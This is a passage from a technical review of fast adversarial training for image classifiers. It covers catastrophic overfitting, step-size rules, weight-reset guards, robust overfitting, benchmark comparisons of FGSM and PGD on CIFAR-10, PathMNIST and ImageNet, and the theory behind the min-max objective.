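The formula can go wrong where the loss is not quadratic, because two gradients alone are not enough to tell a peak from a trough. In the one-dimensional sine example, FGSM lands at a trough, where the slope is zero, so r = 0 and the formula keeps that step.

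The training rule replaces the α in the formula's numerator with a constant, 0.02, and r with a running average over past batches. It also caps α* at 2ε. Each pixel starts from random noise within the budget and then takes a step of random length between 0 and α*, without clipping to the budget. The method adds almost no computation because g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, extended by one layer to the pixels.

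At 8/255, these constants shorten the step only when the average r falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step in all but a few early batches, so its results there come from the random step lengths and not from the adaptation.

The adaptation matters more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The table gives results for an 18-layer network at 8/255, on PathMNIST and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

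| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| Abnormal-example penalty | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM and the abnormal-example penalty have almost no robustness on PathMNIST, though they largely avoid this problem on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Removing the adaptive step from SORA lowered its PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

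The comparison favours SORA in one respect, because two of its settings were calibrated on PathMNIST, while the competing methods used the best settings from earlier work. The paper presents a single group of settings that works on every dataset, but SORA is sensitive to these settings. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. The paper does report a search over settings for some competitors, which found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

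The cosine similarity between the same two gradients can also give early warning of a collapse. *SORA* tracks it during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and in one run it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

### Resetting the weights

Pan accepts that the network may start to collapse and tries to undo it. The remedy uses the running average of the weights, which often stays robust while the current weights collapse. It adds a guard to the training loop:

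1. After each epoch, measure the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
2. Compare this with the best value so far.
3. If it is more than 8 points below the best, replace the current weights with their running average and continue training.

The guard can trigger at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. Benchmark runs already perform the PGD-10 check to choose a checkpoint, so the guard itself adds no computation to them.

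The reset works only if the average is still robust. Pan therefore pairs the guard with a base method that trains on clean images and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, one for each image separately and one for the batch as a whole. Each update takes three forward passes. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step PGD training.

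On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four ResNet-18 runs with the guard averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, and none collapsed. Without the guard, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5%, and the other two averaged 50.67%.

Pan based the 8-point threshold on the training runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with an epoch at least 9.6 points below it, and 8 is about midway between the two. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

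The guard did less than these results suggest. It fired in only one of the four runs, with seed 2 (three times according to the text, four according to a table). The unguarded method had collapsed with seeds 1 and 2, but the guarded run with seed 1 finished healthy without triggering a reset, so something other than a reset must have prevented the collapse. This may be because, as Pan notes, adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse.

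The guard would probably have missed the collapse in the unguarded run with seed 1. That network kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images, while its accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set fell to 25.6%. Pan suggests that it had memorized the held-out images, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that training never uses them. Ten steps may instead have been too few to find the adversarial examples. In either case, a guard that relies on this PGD-10 score cannot detect every collapse.

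A control experiment gives better evidence for the reset itself. Resetting the weights at epoch 18, without any detector, gave 49.99% on the seed that the guard had rescued. A reset at a fixed epoch works only if the trainer knows in advance when the network will collapse. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet the guard never fired, so those results test only the base method.

### What a guarantee would need

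Four clean runs say little about how often a method fails. If a method collapses with probability q, the chance that n independent runs all survive is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest collapse rate that n clean runs leave plausible:

| Clean runs in a row | Collapse rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Pan acknowledges the 53% figure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used five seeds for most settings, and de Jorge and colleagues used three. Their evidence is stronger than a single row suggests because they tested many budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at ten budgets from 7/255 to 16/255, with five seeds each. If all 50 runs had the same risk of failure, the upper limit on that risk would be about 6%. At Pan's training time, 59 runs would take 62 hours, so a much tighter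 estimate is practical on CIFAR-10.

More seeds would still measure the risk of collapse only for one combination of data, network and settings. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM collapsed and plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with robust accuracy of 16.49% for random-start FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Chance or a difference in the training recipe could explain the conflict.

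A method that is stable at one budget on one dataset may also collapse at a smaller budget on another. N-FGSM stayed stable on CIFAR-10 up to 16/255 but had 1.90% robust accuracy on PathMNIST at 8/255. Most of the evidence comes from 18-layer networks on small images, and both GradAlign and N-FGSM needed different settings on the wide network. A fair test of stability would fix a method's settings first, then run many seeds on datasets and networks not used to choose them. It would evaluate the final weights with AutoAttack, because reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a collapse.

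A mathematical guarantee would need a bound on how much the gradient can change across the whole ball, and the bound would have to hold after every weight update. GradAlign checks only one random point for each image. It also averages the penalty over images and trades it off against the training loss, so a few images can have a strongly curved loss while the average penalty stays low.

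## How much robustness extra attack steps buy

Even when a single-step method avoids collapse, it trains on perturbations computed from one gradient, while PGD recomputes the gradient several times before each weight update. How much robustness the extra steps add depends on the perturbation budget, the step size and the rest of the training recipe. The recipe has caused the most confusion because several published comparisons set a well-tuned fast method against a poorly tuned PGD baseline.

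### The gap grows with the budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared training methods across perturbation budgets and found them all almost equally robust up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, so extra attack steps added almost no robustness at those budgets. The loss is nearly linear in a ball that small, and one gradient step finds almost the same corner as ten.

Extra steps started to improve robustness at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, training with PGD-2 instead of random-start FGSM raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 by 3.3 points and required one more forward and backward pass. The next eight steps together added only 1.6 points.

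The gap is much wider at 16/255. With early stopping for both, PGD-10 led random-start FGSM by 8.4 points (30.65% against 22.24%). PGD-10 did better without early stopping, so the gap between the two methods at their best is about 11 points.

To see what the extra steps buy apart from stability, one can compare PGD-10 with single-step training that uses GradAlign, the gradient-alignment penalty. No collapse occurred in the runs below. All figures are accuracies under PGD-50-10, averaged over five seeds:

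| Dataset and budget | One step, GradAlign | Two steps, GradAlign | Ten steps | Ten steps minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.58% | 47.76% | 50.04% | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.88% | 29.80% | 33.24% | 4.4 points |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 42.08% | 47.02% | 52.08% | 10.0 points |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 24.04% | 31.26% | 38.32% | 14.3 points |

Preventing the collapse removes more than half of the gap at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, but a large gap remains on SVHN. A network that gives every SVHN image the most common label scores 18.50%. At 12/255, the single-step network beats that score by only 5.5 points, and the PGD-10 network beats it by almost 20. If anything, tuning GradAlign on the test sets raised the single-step figures.

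These comparisons measure accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack, a stronger test, lowers it more at large budgets. The GradAlign network fell from 47.58% under PGD to 44.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 28.88% to 20.56% at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's AutoAttack comparison included random-start FGSM, which had 42.80% at 8/255, but not PGD-10 training. PGD-10 training's lead at 16/255 could therefore be larger or smaller than the PGD figures suggest.

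Which training attack gives better robustness can also depend on the perturbation budget used in testing. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares one-step and seven-step PGD training under an ℓ2 constraint, which limits the straight-line length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. It tests each network against PGD-20 with ten restarts at a range of budgets. The one-step networks were more accurate against small perturbations, while the seven-step networks were more accurate against large ones.

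### A second step can buy nothing if it is the wrong size

Counting steps is misleading unless the steps are long enough to reach the edge of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained three versions of PGD-2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Starting point | Size of each step | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ε/2 | 45.06% |
| Random | ε | 48.07% |
| Clean image | ε/2 | 48.43% |

The first version did no better than random-start FGSM, which reached 45.10% with half as many gradient steps. Its step size may explain why. If a pixel's gradient stays positive throughout the attack and its perturbation starts at a random value η, two steps of ε/2 bring the perturbation to η + ε, clipped at ε. It reaches that limit only if η is at least zero, which happens half the time, and otherwise ends at ε/2 on average. Two steps of ε always reach the limit, as do two steps of ε/2 from the clean image. The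 first version therefore trains on perturbations that are often too small.

Step size may also explain a discrepancy between papers. In the experiments behind YOPO, a method that reuses each full pass for several attack steps that take little compute, PGD-3 training reached only 32.51% on CIFAR-10. PGD-2 reached 16 points more in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, even though they used a stronger test attack. They think step size is one likely reason. Using the weaker PGD-3 figure as a baseline would make almost any fast method look good.

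### Robust overfitting

The stopping point of training can matter more than the number of attack steps. In ordinary training, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely gets worse. But when Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell for the rest of training while the robust loss on training images kept improving. They named this robust overfitting.

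It appeared on every dataset they tried. The table gives accuracy under PGD for networks trained with PGD, first at the best checkpoint and then averaged over the last five epochs:

| Dataset and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
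| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The loss on CIFAR-10 exceeds the 4.9 points that separated random-start FGSM from PGD-10 in the experiments above. A trainer who runs PGD for too long can therefore throw away more robustness than the extra steps provide. (The ImageNet figure is less certain, since accuracy varied a great deal over the last five epochs.)

Rice and colleagues also observed robust overfitting in Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training, and they treat it as separate from catastrophic overfitting.

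Rice and colleagues' main claim is that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains over PGD training from methods proposed since 2017. One of these methods, TRADES, adds a penalty on the difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Researchers regarded its published accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 as a large advance over PGD training, but that result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training with the same architecture and test attack reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint.

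One objection is that choosing the best checkpoint on the test set leaks information about the test images. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding out 1,000 training images and using them to decide when to stop training. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there, so the leak made little difference.

The other objection is that PGD-20 may not separate the methods well. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, stopped TRADES and PGD training early and tested both with a much stronger mixture of attacks, some of them from AutoAttack. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and PGD training 50.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points over ten PGD runs. TRADES kept a lead of about one point when they added 500,000 extra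 images with machine-generated labels. Rice and colleagues' claim is thus slightly too strong, but the lead is much smaller than the original comparison implied.

Rice and colleagues also found early stopping hard to beat. Smoother learning-rate schedules still produced overfitting and had lower peak robustness. Stronger weight penalties, cutout (which blanks out part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images) all reduced overfitting, but none clearly improved on early stopping. Larger networks were more robust at their best checkpoint, but they also overfitted. Only additional unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear gain, to 59.8% for the ResNet-18.

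Because of robust overfitting, a comparison of attack steps needs the same rule for choosing the final network on both sides. The problem is less visible with the short cyclic schedules of Wong's group, since a 30-epoch run ends before much robust overfitting can occur. PGD training on the older 200-epoch schedule, evaluated at the last epoch, is a much weaker baseline.

### A comparison under one recipe

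Public leaderboards do not isolate the effect of the attack either. *FastAT Benchmark*, published in April 2026, notes that their leading entries differ in architecture and training time, and that many of them use hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The benchmark removes these differences by reimplementing about twenty fast methods in one codebase. Every network has 18 layers, trains for 100 epochs without extra data, and faces AutoAttack at 8/255. A held-out set of training images determines which checkpoint to keep, so robust overfitting affects the methods less. Each figure is an average over three seeds:

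| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 2,066 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 8,129 |
| Free training | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 21.76% ± 0.25 | 1,981 | 13.51% ± 0.12 | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 2,063 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 5,613 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
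| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 26.29% ± 0.16 | 2,657 | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 11,200 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 2,344 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 3,092 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 6,724 | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 28,575 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 7,015 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 28,573 |

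LIET is a single-step method that removes label information during training to prevent collapse. NuAT penalizes the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, measured over a whole batch at once.

How PGD compares with faster training methods depends on whether it uses weight averaging. Against PGD without averaging, LIET is 5.7 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and takes 37% of the time. Of the 19 fast methods in the full CIFAR-10 results, 15 match or beat this baseline. Against PGD with averaging, LIET is 0.5 points less robust, and none of the 19 beats PGD. Averaging added only 73 seconds to PGD training.

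The PGD row with weight averaging is the fairer comparison with LIET. According to the benchmark's description, every method used weight averaging and label smoothing, so neither gave any method an advantage. That cannot be true of both PGD rows, whose names differ only in the averaging. The single-step runs do appear to have used averaging, because Pan later traced the averaged weights through the collapsed runs released with the benchmark. The PGD row without averaging therefore looks like the exception, and comparing it with LIET mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of averaging.

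The baseline in that row is weak even among networks without averaging. The ordinary PGD network that Pang and colleagues trained reaches 48.51%, which would reduce LIET's lead to about 1.5 points.

The extra attack steps in averaged PGD add very little robustness over the best single-step methods. Averaged PGD beats LIET by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, while LIET is ahead by 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between seeds. PGD takes 2.5 to 3 times as long. The gain is considerably larger over the simplest method, random-start FGSM, which trails averaged PGD by 7.4, 5.5 and 3.4 points on the three datasets, or roughly 15% to 20% of PGD's accuracy on each. N-FGSM takes hardly more time than random-start FGSM and recovers more than half of that gap on all three.

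The choice of test attack can reverse the ranking of single-step and multi-step training. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET had 55.97% accuracy and averaged PGD had 54.17%. AutoAttack lowered LIET's accuracy by 6.0 points and averaged PGD's by only 3.7, which put averaged PGD about half a point ahead. The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-100. PGD evaluation overstates the robustness of some single-step networks more than that of PGD-trained ones, so a comparison that uses only PGD will understate the benefit of extra attack steps in training.

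The benchmark paper doesn't state how many steps its PGD training takes, so its results cannot show how robustness changes with step count. It covers a single budget, 8/255, and the results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the gap would be larger at 16/255. Every method also used the same recipe, which may suit some better than others. For example, NuAT nearly matched PGD on CIFAR-10 and failed on the other two datasets, but Pan reports that a similar penalty recovers on CIFAR-100 with a lower weight.

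Pan, the first author of the benchmark, also developed LIET and the three FGSM-UAP methods, which start each attack from a perturbation shared by many images. These are four of the six most robust single-step methods on CIFAR-10. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and the released code makes one possible. However, the results don't uniformly favour Pan's methods. NuAT and FGSM-PGI, from other groups, are about as robust as LIET on CIFAR-10, and PGD with averaging is more robust than all of these methods.

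Pan's later method, which has the weight-reset guard, narrows the gap further. Under AutoAttack it ties with averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and exceeds it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 (27.15%) and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet (20.47%), in roughly half the time. Pan tuned the penalty strength for each dataset but took the PGD results from the benchmark without retuning. Keeping the CIFAR-10 strength on CIFAR-100 lowered the new method's accuracy to 11.2%. These results make it hard to argue that PGD has a large advantage at 8/255, but with such uneven tuning, a 0.25-point lead doesn't show that single-step training has overtaken it.

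### Beyond ten steps

If one well-designed step comes so close to PGD, one would expect little benefit from making PGD itself longer. Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested this as part of a study in which they trained more than 150 robust networks. They varied the number of training steps from 1 to 16 on CIFAR-10 and report the following gains in robust accuracy:

| Change in training steps | Gain | Gain per added step | Passes per weight update |
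|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 2.59 points | 0.65 | 5 to 9 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.75 points | 0.38 | 9 to 11 |
| 10 to 16 | 0.51 points | 0.09 | 11 to 17 |

Going from 10 to 16 steps requires 55% more forward and backward passes and improves robustness by about half a point. The baseline varied by 0.23 points between identical runs, so this gain is barely distinguishable from chance. The paper describes the improvement from more than ten steps as not significant and uses ten steps for its main experiments.

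The jump from four to eight steps seems large compared with the 1.6 points that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gained between two and ten. Step size may account for part of it. Gowal and colleagues start PGD from a random point and normally use steps of 2/255. If they kept that size throughout the ablation, four steps would cover only 8/255, and half of the pixels with a constant gradient sign would stop short of the edge of the ball. The poorly sized PGD-2 lost three points for the same reason. Eight steps cover 16/255, enough to take any pixel from one side of the ball to the other. In that case, the extra steps helped mainly by letting more pixels reach the edge, which larger steps would have done without additional computation.

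Gowal and colleagues also note that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks with masked gradients unless the trainer takes special care. Such care was enough for PGD-2 at 8/255, but PGD-2 became unreliable at 16/255.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In its ablation, training with about five iterations worked as well as training with thirty. Both training and testing used the basic iterative method, a version of PGD that starts from the clean image. Five iterations of that attack fooled the networks about as well as thirty, so the test was unlikely to reveal a benefit from a more thorough search. Gowal's stronger mixture of attacks, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts, was more likely to reveal one, and it showed a gain of about half a point.

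Some other uses of the computation improve robustness more than extra attack steps do. On CIFAR-10, replacing Gowal's 28-layer network with one that has about five times as many weights raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.91%. Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images raised it to 58.41%. Combining larger networks, weight averaging and a smoother activation function gave 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it. Each of these networks trained on ten-step PGD or a similar attack, so almost all of the 15 points between the baseline and the best result came from changes other than a longer attack.

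### ImageNet training with two steps

On ImageNet, each attack step takes so much compute that practitioners have moved towards using very few. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first paper to apply PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 machines, three of them as backups, and processed 1,600 images per weight update.

Long attacks remained necessary for testing. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) lists the accuracy of its ImageNet networks under PGD with 10 to 2,000 steps. One network's accuracy fell from 52.4% under PGD-10 to 43.8% under PGD-100 and 42.0% under PGD-2000, so the 10-step attack overstated its robustness by at least ten points.

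Later ImageNet work saved on the training attack and spent the computation elsewhere. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained all their networks with two steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The budget was 4/255. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also changed the first layer of each, replacing a single operation that cuts the image into patches with a few small convolutions. The table shows robust accuracy for the small versions with the new first layer, as the trainers added one improvement after another:

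| Training recipe, always with two attack steps | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Starting from a network trained on clean images | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Adding heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The recipe added about 12 points for ConvNeXt and 14 for ViT without any extra attack steps. The first row is close to the 36.35% that Shafahi and colleagues measured for PGD-2 training on a ResNet-50 in 2019, although Singh and colleagues used a stronger test. Their best small network reached 50.2% under AutoAttack and their best large one 56.3%, beating the best earlier results by 5.8 and 2.8 points.

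Starting from a network that already classifies clean images well raised accuracy and also helped prevent training from failing. Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely from random weights, and heavy augmentation makes failure more likely. Singh and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt with random starting weights failed to train under heavy augmentation, while the same augmentation helped a pretrained one. A weak attack with a good starting point thus reached robustness that a stronger attack alone had not.

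These results do not measure what a third or tenth attack step would add to the same recipe. In the last row of the table, training for six times as many epochs added 2.0 points for ConvNeXt and 4.1 for ViT. The recipe uses three passes per weight update, so the same computation would allow 17 attack steps per update over the original 50 epochs. Nothing in the CIFAR-10 ablations suggests that 17 steps would add more than the longer training did at a budget as small as 4/255, where the loss is closest to linear. Singh and colleagues later fine-tuned their networks to 8/255, and at that budget the CIFAR-10 evidence gives more reason to expect extra steps to help.

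## What the results mean for the min-max formulation

Networks trained with one or two attack steps can be nearly as robust as networks trained with ten, although the min-max objective calls for the worst perturbation in the ball at every update. Training with a short attack must therefore minimize something other than the worst-case loss.

### What the update leaves out

The loss at the attack's perturbation, δ = A(θ, x), depends on the weights in two ways. They determine the network's output on the attacked image, and they also determine which perturbation the attack picks. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum of two terms:

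> direct term: ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ held fixed
>
> attack term: (change in δ per unit change in θ) · ∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training uses the direct term and drops the attack term. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem.

### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over all perturbations in the ball. The theorem assumes that the ball is closed and bounded, that L is differentiable in the weights for every δ, and that this gradient changes continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope along every direction h in weight space:

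> slope of φ along h = the largest value of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y) among all δ that reach the maximum

If exactly one perturbation reaches the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the direct term at that perturbation.

Networks with ReLU units violate the smoothness condition. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume in weight space, so training should never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses. This version still needs at least one true maximizer, and a point that isn't a maximizer can give a direction of zero, which stops gradient descent.

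PGD may find only a local maximum, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to adversarial training, though the method works in practice. Mądry and colleagues address this by restricting the ball to a region where the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem holds there, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

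This argument would also justify training on a very weak attack, because any perturbation maximises the loss over a region that contains only that perturbation. It would favour strong attacks only if the region covered much of the ball and stayed the same between updates.

### Why one maximizer may not be enough

Mądry and colleagues also drew the corollary that if the gradient at any one maximizer is not zero, a small step against it lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false because the step can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

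The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023), by one of Latorre's co-authors, give a small counterexample. Take one weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives the maximum loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a gradient descent step makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss.

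The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for smooth functions but can fail for others, such as |θ|, which rises in both directions from zero.

In this example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. To avoid this, suppose there is a second weight and the loss is θ₁ + 2δθ₂, so that the worst case is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ₂ = 0 all perturbations again give the same loss, and the gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2). A step of size η against this gradient changes the worst-case loss by −η + 4η = 3η, so the loss rises however small η is. By symmetry, the same happens with δ = −1. But the average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers the worst-case loss by η.

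Latorre and colleagues base their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi takes a finite set of adversarial examples and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients.

Exact ties between maximizers should be rare. Danskin's theorem implies that φ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable almost everywhere. Wherever φ is differentiable, all maximizers give the same gradient, so one is enough to compute it.

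Near-ties can still cause a step to raise the worst-case loss, because real updates have a finite size. In the two-weight example, suppose θ₂ = 0.01. The maximizer is now unique, but a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ₂ to −0.19 and raises the worst-case loss by 0.26. The step lowers that loss only if the learning rate is below about 0.013. Training may also create near-ties, since lowering the highest local maximum in the ball brings it closer to the next one.

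The experiments give little sign that the counterexample matters in ordinary use. Early in training on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales signals using statistics of the current batch). Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalization, the usual design, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher also writes in his slides that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter". The counterexample refutes the corollary, but it hasn't yet led to a better way of training standard networks.

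### What FGSM training minimizes

The update also has a justification that does not need a maximum. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image. Suppose no entry of g is zero at the current weights and g varies continuously near them.

1. FGSM sets δ = ε · sign(g(θ)).
2. A small enough change in the weights changes no sign, so δ stays exactly the same.
3. Near the current weights, the FGSM loss therefore equals L(θ, x + δ, y) with δ constant.
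4. Functions that agree throughout a neighbourhood have the same gradient there, so the attack term is exactly zero.

The usual update therefore follows the true gradient of the FGSM loss. In a ReLU network, g can also change abruptly when a unit switches on or off, so the result may not hold at those points either.

The same reasoning covers PGD with sign steps. If the signs in the first step stay fixed, so does the point it reaches. The second gradient is then computed at the same point, so its signs stay fixed too, and the argument repeats for all k steps. A random start doesn't change this, because it does not depend on the weights. FGSM and PGD training therefore each descend the loss of their own attack. Danskin's theorem is needed only to connect that loss to the worst-case loss, and FGSM's loss can be much further from the worst case than PGD's.

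The FGSM loss also has jumps that the gradient does not capture. When an entry of g passes through zero, FGSM moves that pixel from one edge of its range to the other. This causes no jump if the loss is linear, because a pixel with zero gradient then has no effect, but it can cause one if the loss is curved. For example, if the loss change for two pixels is g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + cδ₁δ₂, with g₁ positive, the FGSM loss jumps by 2cε² as g₂ crosses zero.

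Jumps should be frequent because a typical update probably flips some of the 393,216 pixel signs in a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images. Most jumps will be small while the loss is nearly linear.

### Do networks learn to spoil the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that single-step training can teach a network to lower its FGSM loss by weakening the attack. A network could do this in two ways, and gradient descent favours only one of them.

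The model can lower the loss at the corner that FGSM currently picks while leaving it high elsewhere in the ball, and the direct term rewards this. In the one-dimensional sine example, FGSM chose δ = 1 the whole time that w rose from 2 to 4.71. The attack became useless because the loss at that point fell.

The network can also change its input gradient so that FGSM picks a harmless corner. The update doesn't push the network toward this, because the benefit comes entirely from a jump in which corner FGSM picks. It happens only as a side effect of other changes or through a random movement that crosses the jump. Pan points out, for example, that raising the correct class's lead in the last layer can leave every prediction intact while the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially, so a short attack stalls.

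The claim is therefore true in the limited sense that FGSM training can produce a network on which FGSM is weak, but the training does not optimize for weak attacks. Jumps could still have a lasting effect. After a jump to a lower loss, the gradients would tend to be small and the weights might stay where they are, while a jump to a higher loss would push them onward. If this were the main cause of collapse, the FGSM loss should be lower in the collapsed state. Pan recomputed the attack along the path into collapse, which includes any jumps, and did not find a lower loss, though label smoothing makes that measurement hard to interpret.

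### One step as a good enough maximum

The experiments are consistent with at least three interpretations of the min-max objective. Under the most conservative one, the objective stands, and a single step works only while the loss is close enough to linear for that step to land near the maximum. This explains why single-step and multi-step training produced about equally robust models up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, and why the gap widened at larger budgets. The GradAlign results also fit this interpretation, since its penalty keeps the loss nearly linear and single-step training with it did not collapse.

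Recovery from collapse also supports the min-max formulation. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse to a failure of the inner search. Its method, FGSM-PCO, trains on a mixture of each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch and a new, amplified one built from that example. The old example's weight equals the network's confidence in the correct class on the new example before amplification. If the network is 90% confident, the new perturbation has evidently failed to fool it, and the old example gets 90% of the weight. Wang and colleagues let plain FGSM training collapse at epoch 16 on CIFAR-10, then switched to FGSM-PCO, which restored effective training.

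N-FGSM is harder to reconcile with the min-max formulation. Many of its unclipped training examples lie outside the ball, so they are not approximate solutions of the inner maximization, yet the method is about as robust as GradAlign. A defender of the min-max view could reply that the noise keeps the loss smooth, or that N-FGSM approximates the maximum over a larger ball.

Researchers could test this reading by training with several fast methods and regularly comparing each method's training loss with the loss that a long PGD run with restarts reaches on the same weights. If the min-max view is right, the methods whose losses stay closest to the long attack's should finish with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. A method that ranks near the top despite a large gap would count against the view.

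### The attack as a regularizer

On another reading, the attack only has to push the network towards a smoother function, and how close it comes to the maximum is secondary. If the loss is linear in the input, the FGSM loss is the clean loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. This sum is also the exact worst-case loss, so the two readings differ only where the loss is curved.

Supporters of weaker inner maximizers can point out that, at a budget of 8/255, FGSM training was about nine points more robust with a step of 7/255 than with the full step. They can also cite friendly adversarial training, which stayed robust to PGD at training budgets where ordinary PGD training failed.

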